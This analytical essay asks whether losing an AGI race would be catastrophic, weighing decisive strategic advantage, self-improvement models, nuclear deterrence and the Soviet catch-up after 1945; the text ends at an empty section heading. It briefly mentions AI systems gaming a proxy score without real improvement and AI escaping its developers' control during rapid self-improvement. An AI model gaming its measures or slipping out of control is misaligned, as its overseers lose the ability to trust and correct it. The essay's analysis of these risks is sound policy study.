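# Coming second in a race to AGI: whether it would be a catastrophe, and what saying so does to international cooperation

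## The claim that losing the race to AGI would be a catastrophe

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work, including long tasks done without supervision. An AGI could, for example, do the work of a chip designer or a research chemist for weeks with nobody checking each step. Several companies, mostly in the United States and China, are trying to build one. Many politicians, executives and strategists believe that whoever succeeds first will win everything and that coming second would be a disaster.

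People in Washington use this belief to argue for limits on chip sales to China and against rules that might slow American developers. An official in Beijing could make the same argument about the United States, and a company could make it about a competitor. Whether the argument is sound depends on several separate claims, which speakers tend to combine in one sentence.

### Leaders, laggards and decisive advantages

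The leader is the developer or state that is ahead at a given time, and a laggard is one that is behind it. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told a White House briefing in May 2026 that America led and "China is second", as IANS reported in *China trails US in AI race, says Bessent*. Among companies, Google was a laggard when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022.

The lag is the time a laggard needs to reach the capability the leader has now. Curtis reports in *Bessent calls Anthropic's Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race* that Bessent put China's lag at three to six months in April 2026. On that estimate, Chinese developers would match the American systems of April between July and October. The capability gap is how much weaker the laggard's systems are today. A six-month lag can mean a small gap while AI progresses slowly and a very large one if progress speeds up.

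It also matters what the leader is ahead in. Stefan Bauschard, who writes about education and AI, points out that a country could have the best model on a mathematics benchmark while its rival uses AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. In *The Race to What?* (2026), he wants anyone who warns of a Chinese lead to say which capability they mean, how large the lead is and how long it would last. Most of the statements below don't give these details.

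*Against racing to AGI*, by the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), defines a race as a contest in which each side makes its decisions mainly to reach AGI before the other. A racer avoids anything that would slow its own work and tries to slow its competitors. A government that drops a safety test because its rival has none is racing, while one that funds AI research to get better medicines is not, even if it would enjoy being first. Two countries can therefore compete hard without being in a race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum did not think in 2025 that an AGI race had begun, although they saw the rhetoric moving that way.

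The last term, decisive strategic advantage, comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It means a superiority large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals, which Bostrom called "complete world domination" in 2014. According to the EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage*, whether a technology gives such an advantage depends on the period, since one that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might achieve little now. Domination can be much harder than destruction. A state with nuclear missiles can ruin its enemy's cities, but it does not dominate that enemy if the enemy can fire back. To dominate, it may need to be safe from every attack that others can mount now or later.

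### Who makes the claim

Bessent has put it most bluntly. "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this," he said at a Breitbart News event in Washington in September 2026, in the words that Elgan (2026) quotes in *Let's compete with China on AI social impact*. If China pulled ahead in AI, Bessent added, nothing else would matter. Gonzalez (2026), in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*, read the remark as a sign of anxiety in Washington that Beijing may be catching up. (In May Bessent had described China as "trailing substantially", a month after putting the lag at three to six months.)

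On September 13 a reporter asked President Donald Trump whether the AI industry should slow down or face regulation. Trump answered that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to ABC7 Chicago's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). He also suggested that winning would help with the risks of the technology. The case for racing depends on that second claim, although it drew less attention than the slogan.

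Members of Congress from both parties make similar statements. The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, told reporters that same weekend that losing the American edge "would be a national security threat". Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat whom Elgan also quotes, said that if China leapt ahead, it would have stronger weapons and could step up its cyberattacks on American industry. In an article that his office republished in June, the Republican senator Jim Banks described the contest as economic and military but also "a moral race" (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). In his newspaper column *America Risks Falling Behind Communist China in the AI Development Race*, the former Speaker Newt Gingrich (2026) warned of a weaker economy and a country exposed to its adversaries.

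Such claims predate 2026. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum collect earlier examples. In one, from 2024, Congress's commission on China recommended to it a programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. They also quote the investor Marc Andreessen, who wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI is that China wins global AI dominance".

*Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay on the coming decade of AI, is the fullest early statement of this claim. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, published it in June 2024. Its chapter on international competition, "The Free World Must Prevail", is about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, which he expected to follow soon after AGI. He argued that billions of automated scientists and engineers, working day and night, could fit a century of military progress into less than ten years. To illustrate what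 such a lead would do in battle, he cited the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition had technology 20 to 30 years ahead and won the ground war in 100 hours. Iraq lost more than 3,000 tanks, compared with 31 for the coalition.

Aschenbrenner thought that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be decisive, possibly even against a country with nuclear weapons. He also allowed that a much shorter lead could be enough. If AI systems took over the research that produces better AI systems, a process known as recursive self-improvement, a few months might separate roughly human-level systems from vastly superhuman ones. He therefore wrote that "being months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind", and this was why he had little hope for a safety treaty. He argued that governments that understood AGI well enough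 to fear it would also understand the danger of being late.

His forecasts have since had a mixed record. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on how political coalitions would behave.

Among AI companies, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and competes with the Chinese laboratories it writes about, has made the case at length. Its policy paper *2028*, from May 2026, ranks the prospect of the Chinese Communist Party leading in AI among the greatest threats to a good outcome. The main reason it gives is that authoritarian rulers have always needed large numbers of people to watch and punish everyone else, and powerful AI could remove this limit on repression. Anthropic therefore wants the United States and its allies to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, so that China could not match an American model of 2028 until 2029 or 2030.

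Yet Anthropic objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line, after which one side has won for good. The company expects a continuing contest for advantage. Its disagreement with Aschenbrenner is about more than wording. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a race needs a definite end point (there is no "GDP race") and that a decisive strategic advantage is the only plausible one here. Without one, losing would be much less frightening, because the other countries could resist the winner together and might catch up in time. Anthropic's position is somewhere in between, since it denies that anyone wins conclusively but expects an advantage in computing power to compound into a durable lead.

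The speakers also mean different technologies. Bessent and Trump said "AI", which could mean anything from today's chatbots upward. Anthropic writes about the most capable models at any given time, and Aschenbrenner writes about superintelligence. Evidence that a lead of some months would be decisive in superintelligence is weak evidence that the same lead would be decisive in the systems on sale now.

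### What "coming second" and "catastrophe" can mean

The phrase "coming second" conflates two questions. The first is what happens to the side that gets AGI later. If China built AGI and the United States followed a year later, would Americans still govern themselves, and would their army still deter anyone? The second is what happens to everyone else when the later side gets AGI. If the United States built it first, would the world become more dangerous once China had it as well, or once a fifth company did?

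If the leader uses its head start only to make money, the laggard may suffer very little from being late. But a laggard that rushes might build a system it cannot control, and that system could hurt people everywhere, including the leader's own citizens.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, raised both worries in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September 2026 essay that mostly proposes slowing AI development. In a passage that Bauschard quotes, Amodei (2026) agrees with Bessent that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. He writes that Chinese projects would risk building systems that escape their makers' intentions, and that even if they avoided this, they could dominate democracies militarily, for instance with AI-driven drones. A runaway system from a Chinese laboratory would be dangerous wherever that laboratory placed in the race, but military domination would require China to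 be so far ahead that nobody could counter its drones.

The same mixture appears in the darker of Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028. The company introduces it as a world in which China catches up with and even overtakes America, but in the scenario itself Chinese models are still a few months behind. The harm comes from how quickly China's government and army put nearly-as-good systems to use, and from cheap Chinese AI spreading through other countries' economies. Anthropic is describing the dangers of a rival close behind, which is a reason to want a longer lead but hardly shows what would happen if the United States lost its lead.

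"Catastrophe" also has several meanings. It can mean that a country loses power, whether that is military superiority, markets or influence in world affairs. Johnson's national security threat is of this kind, as is most of what Coons listed. It can also mean that the country's people lose their freedom, which is Anthropic's concern when it writes about automated repression, or that human survival is at stake. One of these can happen without the others. Britain lost its place as the leading world power in the twentieth century but remained a democracy, and a government could win an AGI race and then use its systems to end freedom at home.

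Strong language makes it easy to confuse different senses of "catastrophe". When Aschenbrenner wrote that "the free world's very survival will be at stake", he meant the survival of a group of democracies and their way of life. He also feared for humanity because of new weapons and AI that nobody controls, but those dangers do not depend on China winning. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define a catastrophic risk as the chance of an event that kills at least 100 million people, or of something comparably bad. By that definition, a permanent worldwide dictatorship could be a catastrophe even if it came about without any fighting, but the loss of export markets could not.

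### The argument in four premises

Bauschard complains that the usual case against a Chinese lead goes straight from "China is authoritarian" and "China might lead" to "China could dominate the democracies", with the steps in between missing. Filled in, the argument looks like this:

1. The first to control AGI gains a decisive and lasting advantage.
2. A rival would use that advantage in ways that are disastrous for the loser.
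3. The rival is racing.
4. Racing lowers the total danger.

The conclusion that one's own side should race depends on all four premises. It also depends on the assumption that someone can build AGI fairly soon, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list separately.

Coming second is a setback from which a country can recover, unless the winner gains an advantage that is both decisive and lasting. An overwhelming lead that disappears after eight months helps the winner only if it acts within that time, and a small lead can last for decades without letting the winner dominate its rivals.

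The argument includes a premise about the rival's conduct because power harms the loser only if someone uses it. People who would dread a Chinese victory may feel quite differently about an ally's, even with the same technology and the same lead. Aschenbrenner wrote that he did not know the Chinese leadership's intentions and that it might behave responsibly, but that the record of such regimes made this a bad bet.

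There is much less to fear from moving slowly if the rival is not racing. In 2024 Aschenbrenner saw Chinese companies investing far less in AI than American ones, but, again out of caution, he recommended planning for an all-out Chinese effort.

A simple game shows what this third premise contributes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the racers' view of the world as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. They attach numbers to the outcomes, of which only the order matters:

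| | The other side holds back | The other side races |
|---|---|---|
| **We hold back** | 3 for us, 3 for them | 0 for us, 4 for them |
| **We race** | 4 for us, 0 for them | 2 for us, 2 for them |

Racing gives us the higher payoff in both columns, but for different reasons. If the other side races, racing raises our payoff from 0 to 2, and our motive is fear of coming second. If the other side holds back, racing raises our payoff from 3 to 4, and our motive is the desire to win alone. Only the fear is related to the claim that losing would be a catastrophe, and it applies only if a rival is racing.

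The remaining premise, about total danger, appears least often in public statements. The total includes two kinds of harm. Loss to a rival is the harm that comes from another state or company gaining and using the advantage. Accident risk is the chance that a developer's own system causes great unintended harm, including loss of human control. Racing might reduce the chance of losing while making accidents more likely. If it cuts the chance of losing by ten percentage points and raises the chance of an accident by five, it lowers the total danger only if losing would be more than half as bad as the accident. Someone who thinks of losing as a decline in national power, and of the accident as human extinction, will reject that trade, but someone who expects losing to bring permanent tyranny might accept it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum would also count the chance that a state that fears losing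 starts a war to stop its rival.

Supporters of racing have reasons to think it lowers the total risk. Aschenbrenner argued that a leader with a two-year lead could spend six months making its systems safe, while a leader with a two-month lead could spare no time. Another reason, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report without endorsing the conclusion, is that researchers may need to work with very capable systems to learn how to control them, so slower development would also slow safety research. Aschenbrenner's argument applies once a country has a long lead, but whether racing produces one or leaves the two competitors only weeks apart depends partly on how the rival responds.

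## When a lead in AI would become decisive

The case for racing begins with the premise that whoever controls AGI first gains a lasting advantage that is decisive in Bostrom's sense, meaning they could dominate every rival.

### From AGI to domination

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe why some people expect AGI to let one state dominate its rivals. On this view, whoever controls AGI can automate most labour, including scientific research. Large groups of AGI systems working together then speed up technological progress and economic growth, and may also help a government make better decisions. The state puts its new wealth and knowledge into its armed forces until rivals cannot counter them.

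The argument that a lead would become decisive depends largely on a developer's ability to copy software. Google DeepMind's report *From AGI to ASI*, which the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 summarises in *谷歌官宣3万字路线图* (2026), describes a scenario that starts with 1,000 copies of a human-level system. If growing computing power allowed ten times as many copies each year, there would be 100 million after five years. The report classes 100 million copies that share what they know and think a hundred times faster than people as a superintelligence, even if the underlying model never gets beyond human level.

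The leader has to complete all of these steps before anyone catches up. Most disagreement about the premise is over how much self-improving AI would shorten the steps and whether the leader could keep the benefit to itself.

### How a lag becomes a gap

Suppose AI capability, on some suitable measure, doubles every six months, and the laggard is six months behind. The leader's systems are then twice as capable, and this ratio stays the same as long as both sides improve at the same pace.

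Now suppose the leader's systems become good enough to take over AI research, and this makes its progress ten times faster. The laggard needs another six months to reach the same point. In that time the leader makes ten doublings instead of one. When the laggard's own acceleration begins, the leader's systems are therefore 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as capable as the laggard's, up from twice as capable, even though the lag is still six months.

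| Leader's new pace | Leader's doublings in six months | Gap when the laggard starts to accelerate |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1 | 2 times |
| 3 times faster | 3 | 8 times |
| 10 times faster | 10 | 1,024 times |

A tenfold acceleration can make a lead enormous, but only if the leader keeps it private. If both sides become ten times faster on the same day, perhaps because the discovery behind the acceleration is public, the leader remains only twice as capable as the laggard, who needs only 18 days to reach the leader's current level.

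A factor of 1,000 may also sound more overwhelming than it is. At the old pace, ten doublings would have taken five years, so the leader has in effect gained five years of ordinary AI progress. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) measures progress in "effective compute", which counts both the computing power that goes into AI and how efficiently the software uses it. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so a thousandfold gap is three years of progress, which is how long it took to get from GPT-2 to ChatGPT. That was a big change, but no one can tell from the ratio alone whether a similar change would let one state defeat another.

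### How fast self-improvement could go

Davidson and Houlden, of the research organisation Forethought, tried to estimate whether a tenfold acceleration is realistic. They imagine a company whose AI can replace each human researcher with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. The company gets no new chips, so all further progress has to come from software. Better software provides more research labour, which in turn improves the software.

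Good ideas get harder to find and researchers working in parallel get in each other's way, both of which work against this loop. In the model, each doubling of software efficiency takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before, where r measures the returns to research and p measures how much adding research labour helps when computing power stays fixed. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1.

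Davidson and Houlden estimate that r is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. If p is 0.5, each doubling would take 6% less time than the last at the median value of r, but 68% more time at the lowest. The evidence suggests that progress would accelerate, but it isn't conclusive.

They then ran the model many times with different assumptions. It gave about a 60% chance of three or more years of AI progress within one year, and about a 20% chance of ten or more. It gave about a 40% chance of three years' progress within four months, which is nine times the recent pace. On these estimates, the tenfold burst in the example is possible but less likely than not. They rule out a thirtyfold pace over a whole year unless someone finds a radically new way to build AI. They describe the model as a "back-of-the-envelope calculation" and warn against trusting the exact figures.

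The number of chips is only one of the limits. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, point out that training a new system from scratch takes months and that testing an idea often takes a lot of computing power. They think developers could find ways around both problems. Software efficiency must also have some limit, although nobody knows where it is. Davidson and Houlden guess that, after AI has taken over the research, software could still improve by 6 to 16 factors of ten.

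The leading laboratories already use AI to build AI. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that progress had sped up since the summer, partly because AI was doing more of the work of developing its successors, according to cnBeta's *Google被传接近实现“递归自我改进”突破 AI行业减速呼声引发新争议* (2026). In late November the head of Google DeepMind said earlier models had helped design, develop and test the latest Gemini systems.

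The most detailed figures are also from DeepMind. As of September, AI made 91.3% of the company's code changes, but only 11.9% of merge requests (proposals to add finished code to a project) went through with fewer than three rounds of human instruction. For the rest, people set the direction, corrected the AI or rewrote important parts. *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), reports these figures and concludes that AI is speeding up human researchers but does not yet improve itself independently.

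The article's main reason for doubting an explosion is Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If AI made nine-tenths of the work instantaneous and the last tenth took as long as before, the whole job would go only ten times faster. That last tenth could include training runs, chip deliveries and building data centres. Checking results is also slow. A computer can verify a proof or determine who won a game, but no quick test shows whether a new design for an AI system is a real advance, and a system that grades itself on a substitute measure may learn to score well without improving.

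This shows that the feedback loop in the example has begun in a weak form at several companies at about the same time. But the share of code that AI writes doesn't measure how much faster research goes, so none of this is evidence that one laboratory is about to get far ahead of the others.

### Whether gradual progress would be enough

A lead in AI might become decisive even without a sudden burst of progress. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) accepted for the sake of argument his opponents' view that AI will resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times faster, with many companies and countries taking part. He still put the chance that a single AI project would become able to dominate the world at 30% or more.

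Kokotajlo argued by analogy. He thought that at several points in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. The best warships of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and fighter planes could easily shoot down those of a generation before. If a 30-year lead was enough then, he reasoned, a lead of four months to three years should be enough when everything happens 10 to 100 times faster. He added that leads of that length are fairly common in technology.

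No country got 30 years ahead during the Industrial Revolution, because inventions spread. Britain tried to keep its machines secret and failed. Kokotajlo expected an AI company to do better, since it would have to protect one organisation's secrets for a few years rather than a whole economy's for decades. He noted that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still built its first bomb four years after the United States.

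One weakness of the analogy is that an army sent back 30 years would find nobody able to supply the fuel and parts it needs. Kokotajlo also makes an arithmetic error in his closing scenario. He equates a six-month lead with 15 to 150 years of industrial-era progress, but at 10 to 100 times the speed, six months would equal 5 to 50 years. Much of that range falls short of the 30 years he considered decisive.

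Kokotajlo later found a more serious mistake. He wrote in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that his "original argument was wrong" because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If two identical cars accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows, but the second car remains three seconds behind. Similarly, if every AI project keeps all its discoveries secret, the leader's lead in ideas grows but its lead in time stays the same.

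If the leader instead makes only a tenth of its new discoveries itself and takes the rest from public research, faster public research speeds up both the leader and its rival, and the lead in time shrinks dramatically. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through such an acceleration would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years in the twentieth century.

A narrower claim is harder to dismiss. Kokotajlo still thought that a company would probably gain a decisive advantage if it did about 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a period of rapid progress lasting several years. He quoted Paul Christiano, whose forecast he had started from, as agreeing that a major power could pull ahead in technology and eventually win a war easily, though Christiano doubted that a company could.

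Automation might also make secrets easier to keep. In the online discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, one commenter argues that once AI systems do all the research, no employee will know anything worth leaking and no human spy can join the team. The commenter thinks even a small nation could then outgrow everyone else with a head start of years, or perhaps months, as long as nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. A rival could still try to steal the model or train its own system on the model's answers.

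### How large a gap domination needs

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe AI progress as a series of capability levels, labelled CL-1, CL-2 and so on. They see no reason to expect that at some level AI will suddenly let its owner dominate everyone one level below, as supporters of racing seem to imagine. A country with very advanced AI might well defeat one that has only today's systems, yet have no decisive advantage over one whose AI is slightly worse. To dominate, a country might need to reach CL-30 while its rival is still at CL-15.

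If each level is one doubling in the example above, a six-month lag and a tenfold acceleration put the leader ten levels ahead, five short of the 15 needed. A nine-month lag would be just enough. If self-improvement only tripled the pace of progress, the lag would have to be two and a half years. The 15 is only an illustration, and nobody knows the true number, but the argument implies that the leader has to be far ahead when it crosses some threshold, not just the first to cross it.

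Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as when neither side races, but they don't claim to have ruled out a decisive advantage. With these payoffs, a country no longer has a reason to race just to win alone, though it still has reason to if it fears the other side will race.

Past wars also suggest that domination takes more than superior strength. Mateusz, a researcher writing for the think tank Convergence Analysis, points to Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States was far stronger than its opponents but didn't get the political outcome it wanted. His most extreme case is North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose inhabitants drive visitors away. They use Stone Age tools, yet the outside world hasn't imposed its will on them.

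The island is weak evidence because nobody has much to gain by conquering it, and a modern army could do so in a day if it didn't care how many people it killed. Mateusz's argument is about power at an "acceptable moral cost", and a ruthless leader might accept almost any harm. Iraq and Afghanistan are better examples because the United States did try, for years and at great expense.

### Factories, armies and nuclear weapons

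To win a war with better AI, a country first has to turn it into better equipment. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied how earlier general-purpose technologies spread and doubt that a country could turn AI into military dominance quickly. On this view, military strength depends mainly on having many of the most important weapons, such as drones. Robotics has advanced more slowly than software, so AGI might design an excellent drone long before anyone could make a million of them.

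*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of papers by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), includes the fullest case against the idea that a lead in AGI would bring military domination, by the political scientist James Fearon. Fearon writes that even a brilliant design for a drone swarm needs factories and production processes, and then thousands of decisions about how soldiers will use it, made by people with conflicting interests and incomplete information. AGI might give these people better advice, but it couldn't remove the conflicts between them.

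Situational Awareness compares the military advantage from superintelligence to that from nuclear weapons. This comparison should encourage the leading country less than it seems to, because the United States did not dominate the Soviet Union even when it was the only country with atomic bombs, from 1945 to 1949. Once both had them, neither could safely invade the other.

Fearon thinks AGI would leave this stalemate in place. To escape it, the leading country would have to destroy all its enemy's nuclear weapons in a surprise attack or stop every one the enemy launched. A surprise attack would mean finding submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden stores, and hitting them all at once. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody can rehearse under real conditions. The defender could add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks or move its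 missile submarines into large inland lakes.

A perfect defence looks even harder. Even if a shield stopped every missile, an enemy could smuggle small bombs into the leader's cities or send them to its ports in underwater drones. Russia has already developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, partly because it worries about American missile defences.

Fearon considers North Korea quite secure against invasion because it could strike back with nuclear weapons, even though it has a tiny economy and about 7% of the population of the United States. American superiority hasn't made it give up those weapons. Fearon compares conflict between nuclear states to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk, so a weaker state can win if it cares more about the outcome.

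A commentary published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, takes the opposite view. It describes the winner's period of monopoly as "near infinity for the winner and fatal for the loser", so that the logic of mutual destruction no longer holds. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention that this could happen, for example, if AI became so good at locating warheads and submarines that a first strike looked feasible.

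Fearon replies that the threatened state would take countermeasures. It would need time to do so, and a leader that gained five years of progress in six months might not allow it much. But the leader would also need time to build and install its new sensors and missiles, and its rival could see that something was going on while it did.

Fearon concedes that an early lead could win limited wars. A state that could disable its enemy's communications and protect its own might seize disputed territory, and he worries that better targeting would help a Chinese attack on Taiwan. He has no answer to an AI that could control the minds of generals or heads of state, though he considers this fanciful. Otherwise, the countries with the most to fear from the leading state's army are those without nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed ally.

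### Winning by growth

A country might not need to fight a war for its lead in AI to become decisive. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines whether the leading country could come to produce more than 99% of the world's output without breaking international norms. Economies today grow roughly exponentially, so a country with twice the output of another stays twice as large if both grow at the same percentage rate. After AGI, a country could spend its output on more AI workers and robots, which would produce more output. Its growth rate could then rise as its economy grew.

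In a formula that Forethought uses for illustration, an economy of initial size Y₀ reaches Y₀/(1 − kY₀t) after t years, where k is a constant. If k = 0.01 and two countries start at sizes 2 and 1, they at first grow by 2% and 1% a year. The larger economy is six times the size of the smaller after 40 years and 51 times after 49. The formula gives infinite output at 50 years, so it must fail before then, but it shows how a modest early lead could become overwhelming.

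Forethought raises several objections to its own argument. Countries trade, so the relevant size is that of a trading bloc, and a leader would need more than half of world output to outgrow all the others together. The United States has about a quarter, though with its allies it already has more than half. Cutting off trade would also be expensive, because no country can make everything it needs, especially chips. A leader might accept that cost if it expected to recover within months.

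Forethought finds the spread of technology a more convincing obstacle. American companies would want to sell AGI services abroad, since most of the world's factories and workers are there. A German company might use an American system to learn how to build advanced robots in its existing plant, and those robots would then be in Germany. Forethought concludes that a leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. It also notes that most economists don't expect AGI to accelerate growth very much.

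Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, models the same tug of war between growth and imitation. One equation describes how fast the technology gap between two blocs changes:

rate of change = φ + λ × (technology gap) + β × (deployment gap)

φ is the leader's initial advantage, which fades after a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. The deployment gap is the difference in how widely the two economies use AI, and β measures how much developers learn from that use. λ matters most. If it is negative, the follower tends to catch up by copying. If it is positive, the lead compounds, as it would with recursive self-improvement.

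Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with values drawn from wide ranges. The two blocs converged in about a fifth of them, whether the head start lasted three months or two years. The leader became at least 100 times richer within 20 years in 39% to 62% of them, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly investment responded. A longer head start made the outcome more extreme but hardly changed how often the blocs diverged.

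These percentages are not forecasts, because they depend on Sytsma's choice to draw λ evenly from between −0.30 and 0.50, which gave about five-eighths of all runs self-reinforcing progress from the start. λ was positive in 96% of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap. The other 4% matter more for the debate because they show that a leader could also pull away without an intelligence explosion, mostly by investing its profits in more hardware. Even with self-reinforcing progress, the hundredfold gap took about ten years to appear on average, so in this model a rival has far longer to respond than the few months some people call decisive.

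Sytsma does not claim that the richer bloc could force the other to obey. The American economy is already several hundred times the size of North Korea's, and Fearon argues that this doesn't enable the United States to overthrow the North Korean government. A bloc whose economy outgrew all others might own most of the world's factories and still be unable to coerce its nuclear-armed rivals.

### Whose advantage it would be

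AI gives a state a decisive advantage only if the state controls it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use this point against the objection that an intelligence explosion would quickly put one country far ahead. The faster AI systems design their successors, the less time people have to understand and test them, so the rapid progress that would make a lead overwhelming would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its own systems.

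The models above leave this problem out. Sytsma assumes that AGI works reliably and doesn't escape control, while Davidson and Houlden assume that the company never stops to make sure its systems are safe. A careful leader would stop to check, which would use up its lead. On November 30 Amodei proposed a law that would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a newly trained breakthrough model to help build the next one. In the example with a six-month lag and a tenfold acceleration, one three-month pause would reduce the final gap from 1,024 times to 32 times if the laggard kept working.

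## Whether those who come second catch up

A leader can safely pause only if the laggard stays behind for a while. Laggards have caught up in many important technologies, but some took a few years and others a century. The leaders also gained very different things from their head starts.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The closest thing to a decisive lead in modern history was the four years when only the United States had atomic bombs. It tested the first in July 1945 and dropped two on Japan in August. Japan surrendered within days, though historians still disagree about how much the bombs contributed compared with the Soviet Union's entry into the war.

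American officials hoped the bomb would also make the Soviet Union easier to deal with. In September 1945, at a meeting of foreign ministers in London, Secretary of State James Byrnes joked to his Soviet counterpart, Vyacheslav Molotov, about pulling an atomic bomb out of his hip pocket. Molotov did not give way, and the meeting ended without agreement. Over the next three years the Soviet Union tightened its control of Eastern Europe, rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy, and blocked the roads and railways into West Berlin. The United States sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning (these particular aircraft couldn't carry atomic bombs), but the blockade failed because an airlift supplied the city with food and coal.

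One reason the United States gained so little is that it had very few bombs: nine in 1946, 13 in 1947 and about 50 in 1948. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon assessed the plan for an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. They estimated that it would kill up to 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%. They did not expect this to make the Soviet Union surrender, or to stop its army from advancing into Western Europe.

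The United States also chose not to use all the power it had. A few prominent people, including the mathematician John von Neumann, favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it could build its own bomb. President Truman rejected preventive war, but a more ruthless government might have chosen it.

The American nuclear monopoly ended on August 29, 1949, when the Soviet Union tested a close copy of the bomb dropped on Nagasaki. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, had passed the design to Soviet intelligence. The US government had also published a report in August 1945 that described in general terms how it had made the bomb. Soviet scientists lacked uranium more than they lacked ideas, and they got some of it from stocks that Soviet troops had seized in Germany. In July 1949, the CIA still thought the first Soviet test would most likely come in mid-1953.

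The historian David Holloway estimates in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that spying saved the Soviet Union one to two years. On that estimate, it would have caught up by about 1951 without stolen secrets. Holloway also concludes that the American monopoly made Stalin more careful to avoid war but less willing to compromise, because he didn't want to look frightened. Coming second cost the ruined Soviet Union a great deal of money that it needed for other things, but it kept its independence and its new empire.

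Other historians think the American nuclear monopoly mattered more. Marc Trachtenberg has argued that American strategy in Europe relied on nuclear superiority, and that officials in Washington were alarmed after 1949 because they expected that superiority to decline. The Soviet bomb may also have been one reason Stalin approved North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950. But these arguments are about what the United States lost when the Soviet Union caught up, and they don't show that coming second was a catastrophe for the Soviet Union.

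The comparison with the atomic bomb understates the leader's advantage in a race to AGI in some ways and overstates it in another. An AI system that does research could use four years, or even four months, to extend its owner's lead, whereas an atomic bomb cannot help anyone design a better bomb. An AI developer can also copy its best system as often as its chips allow, but the United States had to make every bomb from scarce uranium or plutonium. The comparison overstates the advantage because the Soviet Union had nothing like an atomic bomb until 1949, while an AI developer in second place already has AI that is only slightly older than the leader's.

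### Electricity, cars and computers

The blogger Scott Alexander bases an argument on this last difference in *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, published on Astral Codex Ten. He notes that Thomas Edison got rich from electricity, but his success didn't particularly advantage America, and every developed country now has electricity. Karl Benz and Henry Ford got rich from cars, yet Toyota and Tesla now matter as much as the companies they founded. The pioneers of computing were mostly British and American, but the centre of chip manufacturing is now in Taiwan. Alexander thinks none of these inventions changed the balance of power, except perhaps computing, when British machines broke German codes in the Second World War.

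Alexander expects AI to be more like the stealth bomber than like nuclear weapons, which a country either had or didn't. When the United States invented the stealth bomber, its enemies had planes that were a little worse and a little less stealthy. A country two years behind in AI would similarly have "slightly worse AIs".

Alexander makes an exception for a fast takeoff, in which AI improves itself so quickly that a China six months ahead could gain fusion power and starships overnight. If there is a threshold beyond which AI improves that fast, reaching it second means losing. He doubts that such a threshold exists, because AI research needs so much computing power. Like Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, he adds that the developer of a system that changed so fast would probably lose control of it. He therefore objects to people who call AI an ordinary technology when discussing safety but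 a race for survival when discussing China.

That objection is fair, but the argument about ordinary technologies is weaker than it looks. Alexander counts only developed countries, and having electricity is part of what makes a country developed. Countries that industrialised late often suffered badly for it. China lost wars to Britain in 1842 and 1860, partly because the British had steam-powered gunboats, and Britain ruled India until 1947. Those lags lasted for generations, so they are weak evidence about a lag of months, but they show that adopting even an ordinary technology late can leave a country vulnerable to those that adopted it earlier.

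Alexander also describes only the two extremes, slow change like electricity's and an overnight takeoff. Davidson and Houlden's model falls between them, far from both. In it, AI that does its own research probably makes at least three years of progress in one year.

### Adoption and national power

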